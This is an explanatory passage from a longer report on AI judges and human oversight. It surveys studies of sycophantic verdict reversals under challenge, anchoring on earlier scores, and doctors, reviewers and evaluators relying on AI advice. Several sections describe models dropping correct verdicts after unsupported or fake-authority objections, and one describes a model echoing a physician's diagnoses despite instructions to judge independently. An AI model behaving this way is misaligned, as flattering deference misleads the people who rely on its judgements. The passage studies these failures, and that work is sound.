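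The dissenting models' explanations in this experiment covered only their own predictions and did not criticise the majority's. A debater has to criticise the opposing case, which gives the person something to check besides the number of votes. Counting votes is also riskier with language models than with these decision trees. The researchers had selected the trees to give varied predictions, whereas AI judges often share biases, so a whole panel can agree on a wrong verdict. A team that wants a useful second opinion could instruct one model to argue against the panel's verdict, with quotes, even when every model agrees.

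## Challenging the AI's verdict

A reviewer who disagrees with an AI judge can challenge it instead of overruling it. A challenge is a message that disputes the verdict and asks the judge to reconsider. Suppose a reviewer tells GPT-4 that the answer about bond purchases isn't accurate, and GPT-4 agrees and withdraws its praise. It may have rechecked the answer and found the mistake about mortgage rates, or it may have agreed without checking. If it would agree with any objection, its new verdict only repeats the reviewer's opinion.

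### Verdicts that change under challenge

Dutta and Moharir tested how easily verdicts change. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini judged which of two chatbot answers was better for each of 100 prompts from two standard benchmarks. The researchers then ran the same prompt again, asked the judge neutrally to reconsider, or challenged its verdict. The challenges expressed doubt without evidence, claimed that outside experts disagreed, or gave an argument. In the first experiment, all three types of challenge favoured the answer the judge had rejected.

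| Follow-up | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Same prompt again | 1% |
| Neutral request to reconsider | 0% |
| Challenge (average of all three) | 49% |
| Challenge claiming authority | 74% |

A team that tested these judges only by running them twice would have concluded that their verdicts were extremely reliable. Claiming the authority of experts was the most effective challenge, although the judges could not check that the experts existed.

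In a second experiment, the researchers chose which answer each challenge would name without regard to the judge's first verdict, so about half of the challenges supported that verdict. This time 19.4% of verdicts changed, or 31.7% when the challenge claimed authority. The judges ended on the named answer 49.4% of the time, compared with 51.3% after a neutral request. These figures imply that about 9% of all verdicts moved towards the named answer and 11% moved away from it, so the challenges changed verdicts without making the judges more likely to choose the named answer.

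The same figures imply that challenges naming the rejected answer changed only about 18% of verdicts in the second experiment, compared with 49% in the first. The paper doesn't explain the gap, so 49% may not be a typical rate. Claims of authority also did less damage in the second experiment, lowering agreement with human preferences by only about three percentage points, compared with a drop from 67% to 48% in the first.

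When the researchers sent a series of challenges, the share of verdicts that differed from the original rose and then fell. It was 10% after an expression of doubt, 39% after a claim of authority and 19% after an argument. The final verdict could therefore depend on when the reviewer stopped challenging the AI.

### What a reversal reveals

People had recorded a preference for 86 of the 100 pairs, so the researchers could check whether reversals were corrections. About 68% of first verdicts matched the human preference. In the first experiment, challenges reversed 45% of those verdicts and 54% of the others. For every 100 verdicts, this gives:

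| First verdict | Verdicts | Reversed | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched human preference | 68 | 30.6 | 37.4 |
| Did not match | 32 | 17.3 | 14.7 |
| Total | 100 | 47.9 | 52.1 |

After the challenges, agreement falls from 68% to about 55% (37.4 + 17.3 matching verdicts per 100). Only 17.3 of the 47.9 reversals (36%) replaced a verdict that was wrong by this standard, so someone who assumes a reversed verdict was wrong will be mistaken nearly two times out of three.

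Before any challenge, a verdict has a 32% chance of being wrong. That chance rises to 36% if the judge reverses its verdict when challenged, and falls to 28% if it doesn't. The judge's response is therefore very weak evidence of whether its first verdict was right.

The judges' explanations are not much help either. When a verdict changed, the new explanation had little in common with the old one. Dutta and Moharir take this as a sign that the judge was rationalising its new answer, but it is weak evidence of that, because a judge that had found a real mistake would also need new reasons.

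### Choosing which verdicts to challenge

The researchers challenged every verdict, whereas a reviewer would challenge only those that looked wrong. Let w be the share of wrong verdicts that the reviewer challenges, and r the share of right ones. If the reversal rates stay the same, challenges improve accuracy when:

32 × w × 0.54 > 68 × r × 0.45

which becomes:

w / r > 30.6 / 17.3 ≈ 1.8

For challenges to improve accuracy overall, reviewers must therefore be more than about 1.8 times as likely to challenge a wrong verdict as a right one. A reviewer who challenged 40% of the wrong verdicts and 20% of the right ones would gain 6.9 correct verdicts per 100 and lose 6.1, a net gain of 0.8.

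The reviewer could also reverse each doubtful verdict without consulting the judge. That would help if w / r were above 68/32, or about 2.1. Asking the judge to reconsider lowers this threshold only to 1.8, so the reviewer still has to tell right verdicts from wrong ones almost unaided.

The more accurate the AI judge is, the more likely a reviewer must be to challenge wrong verdicts rather than right ones for challenges to improve accuracy. In the earlier example of 100 essays, the judge was right on 80, and the reviewer disagreed with 15 of its 20 wrong verdicts and 35 of its 80 right ones. If the reviewer challenged all 50, they would be 1.7 times as likely to challenge a wrong verdict as a right one, but the ratio would need to be above 3.3. At the same reversal rates, these challenges would correct about 8 verdicts and spoil about 16, lowering accuracy from 80% to about 72%.

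These calculations assume that the verdicts people choose to challenge are as easy to reverse as the rest, but those verdicts may be easier to reverse. Challenges changed 75% of verdicts when GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini had initially disagreed about a pair, compared with 43% when they had agreed, and reviewers would probably challenge close cases more often.

The calculations also assume that a reviewer's objections have the same effect as the researchers' scripted ones. A reviewer who points out a real mistake might reverse wrong verdicts far more often than right ones, and so would not need to be as selective about which verdicts to challenge. The calculations also treat the human preference as correct, although people can prefer an answer that contains a mistake.

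### Sycophancy

One likely reason for these reversals is sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. A challenge reveals what the user thinks, while a neutral request to reconsider does not. However, sycophancy explains the first experiment better than the second, where the judges did not move towards the named answer, as they should have if they were deferring to the user. Being questioned may itself make a judge change its verdict.

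Researchers usually blame sycophancy on preference training, which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. People often like to hear that they are right, so the model may learn to tell them so. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation on three small open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. Before preference training, the models were already at least 92% as sycophantic as they were after it. Preference training raised their sycophancy scores in only four of nine comparisons.

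One of the three tests measured how often the models gave up correct answers when a user disputed them. The rates were 51% to 61% before preference training and 45% to 64% afterwards. Developers of larger commercial models may train them differently, but these results suggest that changing how people rate answers would not be enough to remove the problem.

### How newer models respond

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and some newer models are much less sycophantic. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) measures how much a model's support for a claim shifts with the user's apparent belief. A score of 20 means that the model's support shifts about a fifth as far as the user's belief. When users asked ordinary questions, Claude Fable 5 scored 1, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7 and GLM-5.2 scored 28. When users assigned a task that assumed the claim was true, the scores rose to 19, 18 and 70 respectively.

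The test used single messages, so it doesn't show how these models respond when someone disputes a verdict. But it suggests that reviewers should be careful how they phrase requests, because asking an AI judge to write a note explaining why an essay should fail may produce more agreement than asking whether it should fail.

*Jagged Judges*, a Meta study published in August 2026, is a closer test. It covers nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which judged questions such as whether a prompt was harmful or whether an AI had written a text. On average, a single scripted challenge changed 32% of GPT-5's verdicts and 7% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. The most effective opening challenge was a made-up claim that three independent reviewers disagreed. Another model that adapted its arguments to the conversation over ten rounds was even more effective.

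On tasks with known answers, 56% to 63% of the reversals under scripted pressure moved away from the right answer, and 70% did so under the adaptive arguments. So 37% to 44% of reversals under scripted pressure were corrections, close to the 36% for the GPT-4o judges. These shares also depend on how often the first verdicts were right, so the similarity may be partly a coincidence. The researchers chose borderline cases, which makes the judges look less stable than they would be in ordinary use. On an unfiltered sample from one dataset, the share of verdicts changed by scripted pressure was 5 to 13 percentage points lower.

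An AI judge that keeps its verdicts under one kind of challenge may change them under another. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, asked eleven models whether people in short stories had acted wrongly, then compared their answers with and without an objection. An objection that stated the opposite opinion shifted 38% of GPT-5-mini's verdicts, but a mild expression of doubt shifted only 5%. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the opposite opinion shifted 13% and the doubt shifted 22%. Claude Opus 5's verdicts hardly changed under either. These moral questions had no answer key, so the result doesn't show whether Opus 5 would also resist a justified correction.

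### When a challenge leads to a real check

Huang and Zhang also used arithmetic problems, which have right answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both changed many answers when challenged, but only Sonnet's changes were mostly corrections. Sonnet showed its calculations in 15% of replies when nobody objected, and in 70% to 91% under four of the six polite challenges. Between 85% and 94% of those replies with calculations ended on the right answer. Haiku often changed its answer without showing any work, and when the user stated the opposite opinion, it was more likely to abandon a right answer than a wrong one.

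A model needs room to check its answer when challenged. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) asked small open models multiple-choice questions and then told them, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When Qwen3-4B had only about 70 words to reply, it corrected 12% of its wrong answers, and its overall accuracy fell slightly. With room for several hundred words, it corrected 43% of its wrong answers and abandoned 14% of its right ones, raising its accuracy from 66% to about 72%. A team that asks an AI judge to reconsider but allows only a one-word verdict may therefore prevent useful corrections.

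Lee gives a simple rule for when challenging every answer raises accuracy. If c is the share of wrong answers that the model corrects and k is the share of right answers that it gives up, the model's first accuracy must be below:

c / (c + k)

For Qwen3-4B with long replies, this is 0.43/(0.43 + 0.14), or about 76%, above its first accuracy of 66%. For the GPT-4o judges, it is 0.54/(0.54 + 0.45), or about 55%, well below their first accuracy of 68%.

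The type of question may explain part of the difference. A model can redo a sum or a multiple-choice question, but it can't calculate which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) describes a similar pattern, in which models conformed most to scripted opinions when they had no independent way to check their answers. An AI judge's reversal may therefore be more trustworthy on a calculation than on style.

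### Putting the objection to a fresh judge

A reviewer can also put the objection to an AI judge that has not taken part in the conversation. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) tested a close equivalent. Eight models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 4, answered multiple-choice questions, and Kim and Khashabi selected those on which another model had given a different answer. They either presented that answer and its reasoning to the original model as a user's rebuttal, or showed it both answers side by side in a new prompt and asked it to choose. They also tried short, casual objections.

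The last column of the table applies Lee's rule to the average results.

| How the other answer arrived | Right answers given up | Wrong answers corrected | Helps if first accuracy is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side in a new prompt | 31% | 56% | 64% |
| User's rebuttal with full reasoning | 45% | 66% | 59% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 43% | 65% | 60% |
| "The answer should be C." | 76% | 93% | 55% |

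The flat assertion was the most persuasive, although it gave no reasons. The side-by-side comparison corrected fewer wrong answers than the rebuttals, but it also overturned fewer right ones and had the best balance between the two. If 68% of the first answers had been right, as with the GPT-4o judges, it would still have lowered accuracy by about three percentage points, compared with nine or ten for the full rebuttal.

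GPT-4o-mini was an exception. It adopted the other answer more often in the side-by-side comparison (46%) than after a rebuttal (38%), so a team should test this safeguard on its own judge.

The quality of the argument had some influence on the models, but they accepted too many bad objections. When Gemini 2.5 Flash graded a sample of the reasoning, successful rebuttals were slightly better on average than the original answers, and failed ones were worse.

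### Earlier scores in the prompt

A fresh judge is independent only if it doesn't see the previous verdict. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* reports an experiment in which eight models scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the minimum for acceptance. In one version of the prompt, a note described the text as a revision and gave an earlier score, which was actually a random number below 4.

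Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when they saw the note. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average score fell by 0.71 points and its acceptance rate by 22 percentage points. For GPT-4.1, the drops were 0.41 points and 14 percentage points. The note included an attempt number as well as a score, so the experiment can't isolate the score's effect.

The researchers then gave GPT-4.1 messages that people had already labelled, taken from a company's compliance system. On messages an older classifier had got wrong, GPT-4.1 gave the right label 21.6% of the time by itself and 11.3% when it saw the classifier's wrong label. On messages the classifier had got right, showing GPT-4.1 a wrong label lowered its accuracy from 76% to 68%.

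AI judges can follow someone else's earlier verdict too closely, and can also give up their own too easily. In both cases, the surrounding text changes the verdict even though the work being judged is the same.

Telling the judge to ignore earlier scores removed the average loss of accuracy on the compliance messages that the classifier had got right, but it did not reduce the shift in GPT-4.1's score for a summary. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made that shift larger. Leaving the earlier score out of the prompt is simpler and avoids the problem. If the team wants a fresh judge to consider an objection, it can supply the work, the criteria and the two competing arguments, without revealing which one was accepted the first time.

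### Rules for revising a verdict

Dutta and Moharir suggest requiring an AI judge to identify a substantive error in its evaluation before it changes its verdict, but they did not test this rule. Lee tested a looser version by instructing Qwen3-4B not to change an answer without a reason, and found no measurable effect. However, that test allowed only short replies, which left little room to look for a reason.

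An AI judge may name the relevant evidence and still not act on it. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examines cases in which AI judges ruled for or against a claim although the evidence pointed both ways and their instructions let them say so. When the judges first had to list the evidence on each side, they usually wrote down the counterevidence and then ruled against it. When a judge states an error, the statement is therefore most useful if somebody checks it. A reader can check GPT-4's reason if it withdraws its praise because "mortgage rates fall when the Fed buys bonds", but not if it says only that the answer "could be more nuanced". In the second case, the first verdict should probably stand.

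Dutta and Moharir also propose keeping the initial and revised verdicts separate, but they did not test this either. It takes little effort and prevents the latest verdict from replacing a better one unnoticed. In their first experiment, the original verdict matched the human preference in 64% of reversals, so always keeping the original would have worked better than always accepting the revision. A person could instead decide those cases without knowing which verdict came first.

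Another proposal is to use a panel of different models. *Jagged Judges* found that the majority's first verdict was more likely to change under pressure when fewer of the nine models shared it. The level of agreement predicted these changes better than repeated runs of one model, which the Google DeepMind study used for its confidence scores. The paper did not test whether a panel resists challenges, but a team could use the level of agreement to send cases where the models disagree to a person without first asking the judge to reconsider.

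Before letting reviewers challenge an AI judge, a team can measure c and k on cases that experts have settled. It would raise the same objections, worded as its reviewers would write them, to right and wrong verdicts and count how many of each change. It should also test a neutral request to reconsider, because some verdicts may change without any objection. The team can then compare c / (c + k) with the judge's accuracy on the verdicts that reviewers choose to challenge, which will usually be lower than the judge's overall accuracy.

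## Results from medicine, peer review and project selection

Most people in the experiments so far were students or paid online participants. Doctors, peer reviewers and people who select projects know more about what they are judging and have more to lose from a bad decision, so they might use an AI's advice better. In the medical studies, the AI suggests a diagnosis, so those results concern AI advice in general. In the studies of peer review and project selection, it acts as an AI judge. None of these studies randomly assigned professionals to receive the same AI output with or without the chance to question it, so none directly compares one-shot with interactive evaluation.

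### Doctors who chat with an AI

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment from late 2023 in which 50 US physicians had an hour to work through up to six difficult cases based on real patients. Half could question GPT-4 through ChatGPT, and everyone could use their normal reference sources. For each case, the physicians wrote down three possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Other physicians scored the answers without knowing who had used the AI.

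The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the researchers gave GPT-4 each case in a single prompt, its median score was 92%.

The trial lacked one of the four arms that a full test needs, a group that simply read GPT-4's one-shot answer. A score far above 76% in that group would have meant that the problem was probably how the physicians questioned GPT-4, while a score close to 76% would have meant that they were probably reluctant to accept good advice in any form. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, lists three explanations that the researchers proposed but did not test in the trial: poor prompts, anchoring on a first idea, and dismissing correct suggestions that contradicted it.

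Members of the public have even more trouble getting good answers from a chatbot. In the Oxford-led trial by Bean and colleagues, language models such as GPT-4o named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when they received the full description of a medical scenario. People who discussed the scenarios with the same models named one less than 35% of the time, no better than people who used a source of their choice. People often left out details that the models needed, which can't happen when the AI receives the whole case in one prompt.

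A more structured conversation gave better results. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested 70 physicians on the same six cases that Goh and colleagues had used, with a customised version of GPT-4. This time the physicians pasted the whole case into the chat. One group could use the AI's analysis from the start. The other group answered alone, then pasted in their answers along with the case. The AI had instructions to analyse the case independently, compare its view with the physician's, criticise both and invite further discussion.

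Physicians scored 85% on average when the AI went first and 82% when they went first, compared with 75% without the AI. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from either group's score. The 75% comes from the first answers of the physicians who went first, so part of their improvement may come from looking at each case twice.

The order made no significant difference to the total score, but the AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. Anchoring on the AI may have helped here because the AI was usually better than the physicians, but it could also do harm. In the physician-first group, scores on these two parts rose in 52 cases after physicians consulted the AI and fell in 12.

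Much of the benefit may not have required a conversation. In the physician-first group, 14 of the 43 physicians sent the AI only the case and their own answers, and all 14 changed something after reading its analysis. The other 29 chose to continue the discussion, so comparing them with the 14 wouldn't show what the discussion added.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement over the 2023 trial came from the chat's design, because the later participants were more used to AI and watched a demonstration before they started.

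### When the AI repeats the doctor's ideas

The physician-first order unexpectedly influenced the AI's supposedly independent list of diagnoses, even though the AI had explicit instructions to analyse the case before considering the physician's answers. Everett and colleagues checked a small sample of cases and found that the AI's list contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when the AI had seen them, and in 3% when it had not.

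A physician who finds all their own ideas in the AI's list may take this as independent support, even if the AI had already seen those ideas and been influenced by them. The AI judges that gave lower scores after seeing a random earlier score were influenced in a similar way. One solution is to run the AI on the case alone and save its answer before starting a conversation that includes the physician's view.

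Hiding the physician's answers may not be enough if the AI depends on the physician for information. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested a system built on GPT-4o that listened to consultations and displayed a list of possible diagnoses, which it updated as the doctor and patient talked. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. Only the doctors questioned the patients.

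The doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. At least one was correct in 75% of consultations with the AI and 62% without it. The result for the diagnosis they listed first also favoured the AI but was inconclusive. The comparison may overstate how useful the AI is in practice, because the unassisted doctors couldn't look anything up. At least one author is also affiliated with the system's manufacturer.

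The researchers ran the AI in the background during unassisted consultations, which let them count how often doctors agreed with its mistakes by coincidence. When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 56% of consultations where the doctor could see it and 39% where the doctor couldn't. So about 70% of the agreement with wrong suggestions would probably have happened anyway. The difference of 17 percentage points may be due to over-reliance, but it could also be due to chance.

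The doctor and the AI may have made the same mistakes partly because the AI had only the information the doctor asked for. If a doctor never asks a feverish patient about recent travel, both are likely to overlook malaria.

### Wrong advice to trained doctors

A trial in Pakistan measured the effect of wrong advice more directly. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases after 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. All could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, but for half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six.

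About 70% of the physicians chose to consult the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Physicians averaged 85% with correct recommendations and 73% with the flawed set. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the whole gap came from the three altered cases, the errors lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points.

Medical knowledge and training in AI didn't make these physicians immune to bad advice. But the trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether advice that was wrong half the time was worse than none. It also didn't test whether questioning the AI would have helped physicians find the errors.

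Radiologists in a US experiment resisted some kinds of wrong advice better than others. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 radiologists each diagnose 20 cases from a short description and one or more scans. Some worked alone, while others saw a fixed output from GPT-4 that they couldn't question. The output was either a diagnosis alone, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

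Radiologists who saw GPT-4's reasoning were right 12 percentage points more often than those without AI, and 7 points more often than those who saw only its diagnosis. This seems to contradict the Google DeepMind fact-checking study, where reasons led people to repeat the AI's mistakes. But part of the advantage came from GPT-4 being more accurate when it reasoned step by step (right on 80% of cases) than when it gave only a diagnosis (75%). On cases where GPT-4 was right in all three output formats or wrong in all three, showing the reasoning had no significant advantage over showing the diagnosis alone, although a broader analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's correctness still favoured the reasoning.

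When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists followed its diagnosis about 30% of the time, whether or not it came with step-by-step reasoning. With the list of five, they chose the wrong first suggestion in 63% to 80% of cases. Reasons may do less harm when an expert can compare each step with a scan, whereas a ranked list gives them less to check. These figures come from only four to seven wrong diagnoses per format, and GPT-4 was wrong on partly different cases in each format, so case difficulty could explain some of the gap.

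DHInsights (2026) reports on a study in *Nature Medicine* in which primary care physicians and laypeople diagnosed skin lesions with the help of an AI's predictions. Adding explanations to the predictions seemed to do more harm than good in some situations.

### One-shot AI in breast screening

All of these medical trials used written or simulated cases, but a Swedish trial of breast screening, with about 106,000 women, measured what happened to real patients. The AI was an image-recognition system, not a language model. It marked suspicious areas on each set of X-rays and gave the set a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. Radiologists decided whether to call a woman back for further tests, but they could not discuss the score with the AI.

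Gommers and colleagues reported the full results in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* Radiologists using the AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, without an increase in false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with the AI, though this could be due to chance. Interim results had also shown that the AI reduced reading work by 44%.

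People and AI can therefore make better decisions in routine professional work without conversing. The arrangement also resembles the routing that worked in fact-checking, because the score directed the radiologists' time to the riskier cases. The trial compared the whole arrangement with ordinary screening, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from routing and how much from the marks on the X-rays.

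### Better reviews and unknown decisions in peer review

Scientific conferences have run much larger trials of AI judges, but they have not measured whether the final decisions were right. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025), the AI judged reviews rather than papers. ICLR, a large AI conference, randomly selected half of its 2025 reviews to receive feedback. A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet looked for vague criticism, questions already answered in the paper and unprofessional remarks. Reviewers received its suggestions about an hour after submitting a review. They could edit the review or ignore the feedback, but could not reply to the AI.

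One reviewer had asked, "How is the performance on Llama?" The AI replied that the paper seemed to contain results for Llama 2, and the reviewer changed the question to ask about Llama 3 on a particular dataset. The reviewer kept control of the review and could check the AI's claim against the paper.

Reviewers updated 27% of the 18,946 reviews that received AI feedback, compared with 9% of reviews in the control group. Two researchers compared 100 edited reviews with the originals without knowing which was which, and preferred the edited version 89% of the time. However, all 100 came from reviewers who had adopted most of the AI's suggestions. Updated reviews also grew by 80 words on average, and Thakkar and colleagues cite evidence that length strongly biases people's judgements of a review's quality, so it may explain some of the preference.

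The conference accepted 32.3% of papers that had at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8% of the others, which is not a significant difference. The feedback could still have changed which papers the conference accepted. At another conference in 2014, two independent committees reviewing the same papers disagreed on about a quarter of them. Repeating that experiment with AI feedback would show whether the feedback makes decisions more consistent, but not whether it makes them more accurate.

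A later conference, AAAI-26, used AI to review the papers themselves. A system using an OpenAI model reviewed all 22,977 papers in less than a day, for under $1 each. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that every paper also had at least two human reviews at that stage. The AI gave no score or recommendation. Researchers whose papers reached the second phase could respond to its review, but only people took part in the discussion afterwards and made the decisions.

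Authors, reviewers and chairs returned 5,834 survey responses. They rated AI reviews above human ones on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors and raising points they hadn't considered. They also thought AI reviews were more likely to exaggerate minor issues and make technical errors. About 54% found the AI reviews useful and 20% did not.

Among reviewers and chairs, 14% said an AI review had changed their evaluation of a paper and 56% said it had not. These answers can't show whether the changes were improvements, and people may not notice when something they read has influenced them. The survey was voluntary, and there was no comparison group because every paper received an AI review. The study also reports no measure of decision quality.

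The paper includes a test with an answer key. The researchers used one language model to insert 783 errors into published papers and another to check whether the reviews identified them. The full system caught 64% of the errors, while a single prompt caught 43%. The full system had separate stages for different kinds of error and criticised its own draft before producing a final review, so a team can improve an AI judge considerably without a person questioning it. The test did not measure false alarms.

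The system caught 76% of errors concerning a paper's correctness but only 45% of those concerning its significance. Survey respondents most often complained that AI reviews judged novelty and importance poorly. The stage that looked for problems with significance had caught 53% of them by itself, so the system sometimes found a problem and left it out of the final review. A reviewer who could ask to see the notes from each stage might find some of the omitted problems.

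### Written reasons and rejected projects

In project selection, researchers have tested how an AI judge's written reasons affect professional decisions. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, asked 228 evaluators to screen 48 proposals submitted to MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with social benefits. An earlier version of the paper, *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2025), identifies the AI as GPT-4 and the evaluators as 72 experts and 156 community members. Some evaluators worked alone, some saw only GPT-4's recommendation, and some also saw its reasons, but none could question it.

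Evaluators who saw the AI's recommendations were 19 percentage points more likely to agree with them than those who worked alone, and the effect was strongest when the AI recommended rejection. To measure the quality of these decisions, the researchers compared them with in-depth evaluations by independent experts. In the 2025 version of the study, people with AI recommendations did better than people alone, whether or not the AI gave reasons. A newer version, which Wright (2026) quotes in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports an improvement only for recommendations without reasons. In both versions, adding reasons made people follow the AI more often without improving their decisions.

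The written reasons seem to have stopped people from overruling the AI when it was wrong. Evaluators agreed with it more when its reasons were persuasive and consistent across the criteria. An AI judge that misunderstands a proposal at the start may give it low marks on every criterion for the same mistaken reason, so consistency isn't always a good sign.

Wright also reports that the AI's reasons led evaluators to reject substantially more proposals that the expert panel would have advanced. Lane and colleagues worry that these may include unconventional ideas with high potential. A team looking for a few exceptional projects could ask a second person to assess some of the rejected proposals without seeing the AI's reasons. This would take time, and the experiment didn't test it, but otherwise the team might never learn which good proposals it had rejected.

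### Expertise, feedback and ease of checking

Gaube and colleagues argue that catching an AI's errors depends on how easy the errors are to detect, how capable the overseer is and what the overseer can do about them. Professional expertise mainly helps with the overseer's capability. In the 2023 trial, senior physicians gained no more from GPT-4 than physicians still in training, and in the Pakistani trial wrong advice lowered scores despite participants' knowledge of medicine and AI.

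The tasks also differ in how easily people can check the AI and whether they later find out that it was wrong.

| Task | Could people question the AI? | What they could check it against | How they might learn of a mistake in normal work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing written cases | Yes, in the chat trials | Case notes and medical references | The patient's condition changes |
| Breast screening | No | The X-ray | Further tests, or a cancer that appears later |
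| Peer review | No | The paper | Other researchers find an error or fail to repeat the result |
| Project selection | No | The proposal, which can't prove that the idea will succeed | A funded project fails, but a rejected one may never go ahead |

AI output seems most useful when it points an expert to something they can inspect, such as a suspicious area on an X-ray or an overlooked table in a paper. Reasons for rejecting a new project are harder to check because they are partly predictions. The studies differ in too many other ways to prove that this explains their results, but the pattern fits the fact-checking study, where quotes helped people more reliably than the AI's conclusions did.

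Feedback is slow or missing in several of these jobs, so professionals may work with an AI judge for years without learning which of its mistakes they accept. Questioning the judge doesn't solve this problem by itself. A peer reviewer might find the passage behind an AI's criticism that way, but someone screening new projects could get only more arguments for the same prediction.

A conference could test this by combining the methods of the two peer-review studies. It would give volunteer reviewers papers with known errors, along with an AI review that missed some of those errors and raised a few false alarms. A random half of the reviewers would be able to question the AI. The conference could then count the real errors each group found and the false alarms each group accepted.
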